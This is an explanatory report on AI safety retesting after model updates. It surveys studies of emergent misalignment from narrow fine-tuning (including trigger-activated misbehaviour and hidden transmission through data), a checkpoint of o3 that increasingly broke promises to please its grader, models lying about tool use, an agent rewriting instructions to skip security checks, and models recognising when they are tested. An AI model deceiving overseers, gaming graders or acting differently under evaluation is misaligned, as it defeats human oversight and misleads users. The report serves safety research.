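Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council found much less damage in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks until the models were good at them, as a real user would. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, typically less than 1% of the model's size. They gave the models 1,840 harmful questions and used an automated judge, Llama Guard 3, to flag harmful answers. The table gives the share of answers flagged for the version that did best at each task.

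| Model | Before | After school maths | After science questions with reasoning | After one-letter multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% |

Most of the maths and science results are close to the starting point, and Qwen-3-4B became much safer. The two large increases in the last column are probably artefacts. After learning to answer with one letter, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, even though a reply of "C" doesn't help an attacker.

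By contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same school maths problems weakened its safety substantially, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. In the Canadian experiments, safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, so a longer and therefore larger update often weakened safety less than a shorter one.

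The choice of test also matters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after the maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked clearly safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. A developer that ran only one of these sets would have reached a confident conclusion that the other contradicted.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave when nobody asks it for anything harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending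 violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Three controls helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so programming data alone was not enough.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not either if the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent the examples imply matters as well as their content.
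- Models trained to obey harmful requests obeyed them, but did not show the same broad misbehaviour.

The models trained on insecure code usually kept refusing explicitly harmful requests, so a retest that measured only refusals could have passed a model that gave ordinary users dangerous advice they hadn't asked for. Betley and colleagues also produced versions that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. An ordinary test would almost certainly miss this misbehavior.

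Later experiments produced the effect with other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after training on a medical dataset, 34.5% on a financial one and 27.3% on a sports one. These rates are based on eight answers to each of 168 unrelated prompts.

Models can also become misaligned without training on openly bad advice. In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) used datasets about aesthetic preferences and toilet humour, neither with malicious content, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time respectively. Checking the training data may not reveal the danger. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers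 and the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. This matters for developers that train new versions on the output of old ones.

The effect may also not be robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it sensitive to details as minor as the length of the answers in the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of that improvement depended on a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

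### The same training on eight models

If the size of an update determined its effect, the same update should affect similar models similarly. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, using the same training settings throughout. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out items about the training data's subject.

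Their measure is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of misbehaviour rose from 20% to 60%, its shift would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives each model's average shift and the average change in its scores on three capability tests.

| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in capability, percentage points |
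|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The same training recipe had a large effect on one model and almost none on another, and the number of weights in a model did not predict the size of the effect. Capability scores were also a poor predictor. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B behaved considerably worse after training, but their capability scores changed by less than two points, so a trigger based on capability gains would not have led to a retest of either model.

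The two newest models were the most resistant, which may be good news, but Qwen3.8-27B's result may also be due to the fine-tuning method, which left part of the model's unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the exact ranking might change if they repeated the training.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no shift, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misbehaviour in this experiment.

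The experiment also tested a common shortcut, the eight questions from Betley and colleagues that many studies of emergent misalignment rely on. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but the longer test detected a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The short test ranked the overall severity of changes well but was much worse at showing which behaviour had changed.

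### Early and late versions of o3

Fine-tuning experiments usually last minutes or hours, while a developer may continue reinforcement learning on a frontier model for much longer. During that training, the model can learn to do what its developer wants or to do whatever it predicts will score well with the grader, which is usually an automated program. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

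Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run had aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one experiment, they compared an early checkpoint with a late one:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second set reversed the two preferences.
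2. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on the first set and another copy on the second.
3. They gave every copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Breaking the promise was the way to finish the task.
4. They counted broken promises in about 300 attempts per copy.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
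|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what the grader appeared to reward. When honesty clearly earned a high score, the late checkpoint's dishonesty rate was 9%, compared with 24% for the early checkpoint. A retest under that condition could therefore have shown an improvement, even though the later model was much more likely to lie under other conditions.

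Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 programming tests, the tendency to follow the grader's preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law grew during training. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and weaker or uncertain on the other two. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

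This is strong evidence that a model's motives can shift during a single training run, but weaker evidence about small updates, because the early and late checkpoints come from opposite ends of a large run. The o3 that OpenAI sold was a different model from these checkpoints, which had no safety training. The result comes from one run, and the fictional documents may have changed the models in ways the team did not intend. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is a real-world parallel, since OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal.

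### Compression, context and memory

The PrecisionDiff search described earlier found inputs that a model answers differently in another number format, but it did not measure the average effect of compression on safety. A test that reports only the average refusal rate could also miss a problem. For example, the original and compressed models might each refuse 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, but the 20 that the compressed model answers could all be requests that the original refused.

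New instructions can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same, as happened with Grok. Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt with each training set, so they also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo under several prompts before fine-tuning it. Its rate of harmful answers to the same requests ranged from 1.8% to 5.5% across three of these prompts.

The material in a model's context can have a larger effect. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put bad answers about finance or false beliefs into the context and then measured misalignment on 16 questions. When the bad answers were demonstrations for the model to continue, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers up to 40.6% of the time and Grok 4.1 about 13%. When similar material was presented as documents, the rates fell to between 0% and 3.6%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers in either case,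 but the researchers tested them only with the false-belief examples and scored about 30 answers per condition.

A memory feature also puts earlier material into a model's context. These results suggest but don't prove that a developer should test how the product behaves when its memory is full of bad exchanges. Tests that start every conversation with an empty memory can't measure that behavior.

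Agents that edit their own instructions can pass a fault on to later versions. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system in which one agent rewrites another's instructions to improve its scores. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that the agents could solve more easily by skipping a security check on websites. The first agent added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited that instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Retesting only the latest edit would not have found the fault, because an earlier edit introduced it.

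### A region of guaranteed updates

Developers could also limit an update in advance so that it cannot break a chosen property. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a method that calculates how far each weight can move. It works in five steps:

1. The developer chooses a property it can score, such as accuracy on a set of examples, and the worst average score it will accept.
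2. It gives each weight a lowest and a highest allowed value. Together, these ranges form a box around the current model.
3. An algorithm carries the ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates a limit on how bad the result could be for any weights inside the box.
4. The algorithm enlarges the box for as long as that limit remains acceptable.
5. After any later training, the developer moves each weight that has left its range back to the nearest allowed value.

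If T is the box, φ measures errors and δ is the highest acceptable average, the guarantee is

average of φ(θ′) ≤ δ for every set of weights θ′ in T

A hypothetical model with two weights refuses a certain harmful request whenever its score, 2w₁ + w₂, is above zero. With w₁ at 1.0 and w₂ at 0.5, the score is 2.5. If w₁ may range from 0.6 to 1.4 and w₂ from −0.2 to 1.2, the lowest possible score is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so every model within these ranges refuses. If new training changed the weights to −0.5 and 0.9, the score would be −0.1 and the model would answer the request. Moving w₁ back to 0.6, the nearest value in its range, would raise the score to 2.1, and the model would refuse again.

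This example also shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its safety, because the effect depends on which weights change and in which direction. Raising either weight by any amount would be safe, while lowering w₁ by 1.3 would be enough to break the refusal.

The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses later, so the developer does not have to retest that property. It does depend on the original test set, because a finite set of examples only approximates the situations the model will meet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore subtract a safety margin. For an error rate measured on N examples, with a probability β that the guarantee is wrong, the margin is

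√(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

With 1,000 examples and a 5% chance of being wrong, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. So to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the calculated worst case on the examples would have to be at most 6.1%.

The team tested the method only on small networks or small parts of large ones. One test used an image classifier with two small convolutional layers and one other layer. In another, the team trained a larger image network normally on the first task and then updated only its final layer. In the language experiments, models from OpenAI and other companies converted text into fixed numerical representations, and the team applied the guarantee to a single layer that sorted the text into categories such as hateful or not hateful. None of these experiments produced a guarantee about the behaviour of a chatbot that writes its own answers.

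Scaling up is difficult because the calculated limits become looser as a network gets deeper and wider. To keep the guarantee, the algorithm may have to leave the weights in the early layers almost unchanged, which restricts how much the model can learn.

Even at full scale, the guarantee would cover only the properties someone had specified. A box that preserved refusals could still allow flattery or deception to increase. The guarantee also applies only to average behavior over a certain kind of input, while attackers look for exceptions. A new system prompt or tool could introduce inputs unlike the original examples even if the weights stayed inside the box.

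### How often routine updates cause harm

The experiments show that small changes can have large effects on safety, but they don't show how often routine updates do. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained their models on flawed code, and Domingues and colleagues chose datasets that they expected to cause misalignment. Many of the experiments with fine-tuning on harmless data also leave out examples of refusals, which a developer can add when it updates a model.

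There is some evidence that mixing in good data helps. In one follow-up study that Betley and colleagues summarise, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared, and a little further training on good examples reduced it. A developer that accidentally includes a few bad examples in a large, varied training set might therefore see no effect. By contrast, the ten harmful examples that disabled GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were all of its extra training data.

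Studies of models published online do not settle the question either. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started with about 2,700 modified versions of four small open models. It selected well-documented versions, deliberately included some that their makers had designed to be unsafe, and kept 14 for the final evaluation. This selection suits a test of a repair method, but the share of unsafe models in the sample is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary updates.

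The evidence is strong enough to show that developers should not skip safety tests on new weights just because an update used little data or computing power, or because capability scores stayed the same. But not every small update necessarily needs a full assessment, since many of the harmless updates in these experiments changed little. To estimate how often small updates cause harm, a developer could run the same broad set of safety tests before and after each update in a random sample of its own routine updates.

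## Shorter retests: how they work and how well they predict problems

Running a broad set of tests before and after every update would find many regressions, but it could take almost as much work as the full assessments that developers hope to avoid. Researchers have looked for ways to learn nearly as much with less work, such as asking fewer questions, allowing a small stated loss, replaying old conversations, or studying only the answers that changed. Most of the published evidence on these methods comes from small models, simulations, or comparisons between very different models. The main exception is OpenAI's work on replay.

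### A few questions that predict the whole score

Nearly every model handles some safety questions in the same way, so those questions reveal little about a new version. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human exams, identifies the questions that separate one model from another. It gives each model an ability θ and each question two numbers. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering safely, and the discrimination a measures how sharply that chance rises around b. The chance of a safe answer is

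P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the information that a tester gains from the question is a²P(1 − P). For a model with θ = 1, a question with b = 1 and a = 2 has a 50% chance of a safe answer and an information value of 1. If b were −2, the model would answer safely 99.8% of the time and the information value would be about 0.01. The tester would need a hundred questions of the easier kind to learn as much as from one of the harder kind.

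A retest of this type has four steps:

1. The developer gives the full benchmark to many existing models and records every answer.
2. It estimates a and b for each question.
3. It asks the new version the most informative question, updates its estimate of θ, and chooses the next question accordingly.
4. After ten or so questions, it converts θ into a predicted score on the full benchmark.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested shortened versions of eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten selected questions predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions, and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests got longer, and at 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

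Results also differ between benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an adaptive method needed only six of one benchmark's 5,694 questions to rank models almost as the whole benchmark did (rank correlation 0.91). On SafetyBench, the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000 questions, while 556 random questions reached 0.90.

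A retest has to detect when one model has become slightly worse. That is much harder than ranking the 192 models, which ranged from about a billion weights to about a trillion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a fixed 25-question test of how strictly models refuse, and its typical error was 4.7 percentage points. A test with that much error could easily miss a fall in refusals from 98% to 95%.

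A more serious problem is that most methods for predicting a full benchmark score from a few questions may not help when an update makes a model stronger. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 questions per new model. When the new models resembled the old ones, the best method was a simple one that drew questions at random and used the old models' results to learn how scores on those questions related to full scores. This cut the error by 37% on average compared with reporting the score on the random questions. When the new models were better than all the old ones, most methods did no better than that unadjusted score. One method that corrects for this kind of bias still helped modestly.

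Prediction is most reliable for small updates, because a point release usually resembles its predecessor. It is least reliable for updates that bring an unexpectedly large improvement, which are also the ones that most need a full assessment. According to *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), earlier prediction methods all need question-by-question results from models tested on the same questions. A developer has these results for its own models, but an outside tester may not.

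A short test should score different behaviours separately. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A single average score could therefore stay level while a model refused more requests of both kinds.

### Showing that the new version is not much worse

A developer often needs to know only whether an update has done any damage, not the model's exact score. A small test rarely finds a statistically significant drop, even when the damage is real, so the lack of one is not enough reason to release the model.

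A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof:

1. Before testing, the developer sets a margin, the largest loss it will accept compared with the reference model.
2. It gives both versions the same fresh set of prompts.
3. It calculates the difference in their scores and the uncertainty of that difference.
4. It releases the new version only if even the pessimistic end of the estimate lies within the margin. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

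Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set out the difference between the two approaches. If D is the measured change in the score, σ its standard error, ε the margin and z a constant (1.645 for 95% confidence), the rules are

no harm detected: D + zσ ≥ −ε

non-inferiority: D − zσ ≥ −ε

The two rules differ only in one sign, which determines whether a less precise test makes passing easier or harder. Under the first rule, a larger standard error σ makes passing easier, so a developer could get almost any model through by testing it less. Suppose an update has lowered a score by 20 points, the margin is five points and σ is ten. The model would pass 56% of the time under the first rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the second.

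Zhang, Wu and Qian also simulated a model with 32 separate scores, one of which had fallen by 0.022, just over the allowed margin of 0.020. With 512 examples per score, the first rule allowed release in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. Missing such a small breach would have done little harm. When they applied the non-inferiority rule to real digit-recognition models, it rejected every update, including some that had improved average accuracy, because there was too little data to rule out a loss. They did not test it on large language models.

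How much data is enough depends on how rare the failures are. To detect a rise from a failure rate p₁ to p₂ four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

trials. For a rise from 1% to 2%, that is about 2,300. To show instead that a version with an unchanged 1% failure rate is less than one point worse than the reference, the developer would need about 1,200 trials per version with a one-sided test. With a margin of a tenth of a point, it would need more than 120,000.

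A test with no failures also leaves some doubt. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average still has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. Zero failures in 3,000 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.1%, or a thousand failures in every million requests of that kind. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after N trials without a failure is 3 ÷ N, so lowering it to one in a million would take three million such trials.

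### Forty tests, ten releases

An abbreviated retest usually covers many behaviours at once. If a developer runs 40 independent tests for harm at the 5% level on a model that has not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

False alarms can eliminate the savings from abbreviated retests. In the illustrative budget earlier, an abbreviated retest cost $0.2 million and a full assessment $2.4 million. If any alarm led to a full assessment, the average cost for a harmless update would be about $2.3 million.

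The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each alarm needs much stronger evidence. But the test that had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would then have only about a one-in-three chance. Getting back to 80% would take about 4,900 trials per version instead of 2,300. Confirming each alarm with new prompts takes fewer trials, because most of the 40 tests would not need it.

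Non-inferiority tests do not need that correction if the model has to pass all of them. A model that is unsafe in one respect has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that respect, however many other tests it takes. But requiring a model to pass every test makes an acceptable model more likely to fail. If an acceptable model has a 95% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests, it has only a 13% chance of passing all of them.

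Repeated attempts are also risky. If a developer keeps adjusting a rejected model and retesting it on the same prompts, a version will eventually pass by luck. In a simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian with 100 harmful candidates, picking any that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A developer that repairs a model after a failed retest therefore needs to use new prompts or plan in advance for several attempts.

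Small losses can add up across releases. Suppose the reference model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and each release passes if its refusal rate is no more than two percentage points below that of the previous release. After ten releases, the rate could be 78% even though every release passed. If the developer instead compares each release with the original reference model, a release that refuses fewer than 96% of harmful requests will fail, barring measurement error.

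### Replaying old conversations

A fixed test cannot measure a problem that nobody thought to include, as with the flattery in the GPT-4o update. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company describes a method that starts with what users really ask:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after a message from the user.
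2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before.
4. Other automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations, so that OpenAI can compare the forecast with what happened.

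OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the full results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The method's best-known result is that it correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Each case involved a type of disallowed content, such as hateful or violent material, whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%. Across all 27 changes in those categories, including smaller ones, the method was right 20 times (74%). OpenAI's older method, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was right on 7 of the 13 large changes and 16 of all 27.

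The 74% figure better reflects a developer's situation before a release, when the developer cannot yet know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. But small changes are harder to predict and less important, so it is reasonable to judge the method mainly on large ones.

OpenAI also reports a median error of 1.5 times. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 give a median error of just under 1.5 times across 20 categories. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, its predecessor in the study, would also have given a median error of about 1.5 times. On the paper's main statistical measure, the replay did not beat that assumption overall. The replay did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, and a developer looking for regressions cannot assume that nothing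 has changed.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

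Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, so a developer relying on it would have expected the problem to almost disappear when it was about to triple. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

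The published comparisons for GPT-5.4 also use forecasts that OpenAI registered after the launch, on 20 April 2026, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. OpenAI had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the launch, but then improved its software and made new forecasts. In the earlier set, the advantage over the older method was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.13).

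The method has had one clear success in finding a new problem, though in hindsight. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated auditor found it when the team later replayed conversations through that model.

Replay is unsuitable for detecting rare harms. OpenAI does not expect to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, yet a service with a billion conversations a week would produce about a hundred such failures weekly. Few ordinary users attack a model or ask for help with a weapon, so a random sample barely tests the model's safeguards. OpenAI therefore describes replay as a supplement to red-teaming and targeted tests.

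Old conversations also provide little evidence about new features. The study excluded file attachments, business accounts and API use, and the new model wrote only one reply in each conversation. Agents are harder still to test this way because their actions change files and websites. OpenAI had another model simulate the agents' tools, with access to a copy of the original code and a record of earlier tool responses. A separate model then did no better than chance at distinguishing real sessions from simulated ones.

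Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. This may be accurate enough to detect a large regression in a model whose developer publishes nothing.

### Looking where the answers changed

Two versions can have the same score and still behave differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not tell apart. More than half were snapshots or size variants from the same company. Yet a typical pair gave differently graded answers to 1,052 of about 5,000 questions. A developer can use such differences to decide where human testers should spend their time:

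1. It gives both versions the same prompts and grades the answers in the same way.
2. It sets aside the prompts on which the versions agree.
3. It groups the rest by subject and by the kind of change, such as a refusal that has turned into an answer.
4. Human testers read samples from each group and then try to provoke the same behaviour with new prompts.

When each answer is either right or wrong, two versions that give the same answer to 98% of requests can differ in error rate by at most two percentage points. If the sample is large enough, a developer that accepts a three-point drop in accuracy can therefore approve the update without checking whether any of the answers are right. If the versions disagree more often, people only need to check the answers that differ.

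*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) turned this into a formal procedure and tested it on 785 pairs of models. It approved 56% of harmless updates without any human checks. For updates that did need them, the median was 327 checks, compared with 2,906 when people checked answers at random. The procedure can also spread one error allowance across a long series of updates, so the chance of wrongly approving one does not grow with each release.

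The guarantee does not cover open-ended text, which is most of what a chatbot produces. Two versions rarely write the same paragraph, so almost every answer would count as a disagreement. The language models in the study had up to 1.4 billion weights and only sorted text into categories. A developer could have a grader label each chatbot answer "refused" or "complied" and compare the labels, but two "complied" answers can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

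Comparing versions can reveal regressions that average scores hide. Researchers used *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, to compare successive versions on altered inputs. It flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Of the three updates compared, distillation into a smaller model produced the most regressions. The evaluation covered only a few versions of one kind of program and does not show how many regressions the tool missed.

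Predicting which answers will get worse without examining them would take even less work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions that an old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. It found no single warning sign that worked everywhere. For now, a developer has to run both versions and grade the results.

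A developer can also compare the two models' internal activity. It would give both the same prompts and look for features (recurring patterns of activity that correspond to a concept or behaviour) that had become stronger or weaker. Testers could then concentrate on the prompts with the largest changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes checking whether the features responsible for refusals survive an update. Such a check might detect damage before it affected the model's answers. But according to the article, mature methods for following features through training did not yet exist, so comparing features is a promising way to find possible problems but doesn't justify skipping behavioural tests.

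### When a shorter test is worth the risk

A shorter test is justified when the expected harm from the extra regressions it misses is less than the cost it saves:

q × (m₁ − m₂) × H < C₂ − C₁

q is the chance that the update causes a given regression, m₁ and m₂ are the chances that the shorter test and the full assessment, respectively, miss it, H is the harm if it reaches users, and C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two tests. The example below uses invented risks and the $2.2 million saving from the illustrative budget.

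| | Ruder answers and bad everyday advice | More help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the update causes it | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the shorter test misses it | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that the full assessment misses it | 10% | 40% |
| Extra chance of releasing it | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harm if released | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Expected extra harm | $0.2 million | $5 million |
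| Better choice | Shorter test | Full assessment |

The regression in the last column is 50 times less likely, but it would do 500 times as much harm and the shorter test detects it poorly, so the answer is reversed.

The result is also sensitive to the estimated chance of that regression. If the chance were 0.04% instead of 0.1%, the expected extra harm would be $2 million and the shorter test would be the better choice. No one could use public records to distinguish those two probabilities. For severe harms, the formula is therefore more useful for working out what a developer would have to believe to justify the shorter test. In this example, the developer would have to be confident that the chance was below about 0.044%, and it should be able to explain why. Unchanged weights might be a good reason, but a version number that rose by only 0.1 would not be.

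A longer test delays a product that may help people, and the right-hand side should include that loss. H, on the other side, should include harm to everyone. The developer pays for the tests, but other people may suffer most of the damage, so a company that counted only its own losses would shorten its tests too often.

Developers can apply the rule to each risk separately, spending weeks on biology while checking tone and everyday advice overnight. A short test can even be better than a longer one, as a quick check for flattery would probably have been for GPT-4o. In that case m₁ is smaller than m₂, so there is no trade-off.

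### Models that recognise the test

Every method so far relies on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell the two apart. When asked which session records came from tests, it picked out 99% to 100% of the traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. In tests for scheming, its reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

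These figures are a good argument for including replay in a retest, although a model's ability to recognise a test when asked does not prove that it behaves differently in one. The argument is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities or elaborate attacks, because these rarely occur in ordinary conversations.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for test-only behaviour in the pattern of a model's answers. A model that handles hard questions safely but fails easy ones has an unlikely pattern, even if its total score looks normal. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible under evaluation, either on every question or only on certain ones. Using the pattern alone, they detected at least 90% of the selective cases but only 35% of the cases where a model was cautious on every question. When they also compared each model with its own earlier ability score, they detected 94% to 97% of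 cases across all three kinds of instruction.

That second check is much less useful after an update. The new version's ability score may have risen because the developer made the model safer or because the model has become better at recognising tests, and testers cannot tell which from the score. The models in the experiment were also following an instruction, and a model that had learned in training to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

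### New abilities and saturated tests

Old tests can miss a new ability. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's results on many benchmarks from a few, but some benchmarks have no good substitute, such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models had very low scores. The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing models with broad tests of reasoning and science, because scores on these tend to rise together with more specialised skills. It adds that experts should look for cases where two models do equally well in general but one has improved at something dangerous.

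A sensible retest therefore includes some tasks that the reference model could not do. If the new version completes several of them, the old results no longer describe it, which is enough to trigger a full assessment. A few open-ended sessions with expert testers serve the same purpose for abilities that no existing task covers.

Saturation, where models score close to the maximum, is a bigger problem for some tests than for others. If the reference model already solves 97% of a set of hacking challenges, its successor can improve by at most three percentage points, however much more dangerous it has become. A refusal test with a score of 97% can still show that a model has become less safe, because the score has plenty of room to fall, but it is much worse at showing which of two good models is safer. On one red-teaming benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored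 above 95%. They could still separate these models by giving more weight to the most informative questions, but that only works while some models fail some of those questions.

### Systems that learn while people use them

Comparing a model's versions requires distinct versions, which a system lacks if its weights change continuously as it learns from users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers such systems, which differ from those with only a memory feature, since memory doesn't change the weights. One of its examples is a coding assistant that learns from users who object to its refusals. Most of these users have honest reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change it.

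When the article appeared in January 2026, learning of this kind had not reached frontier models at scale. The article suggests setting limits on how far a system may drift from the version evaluators tested, evaluating the system again when it exceeds them, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. It also suggests keeping the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn.

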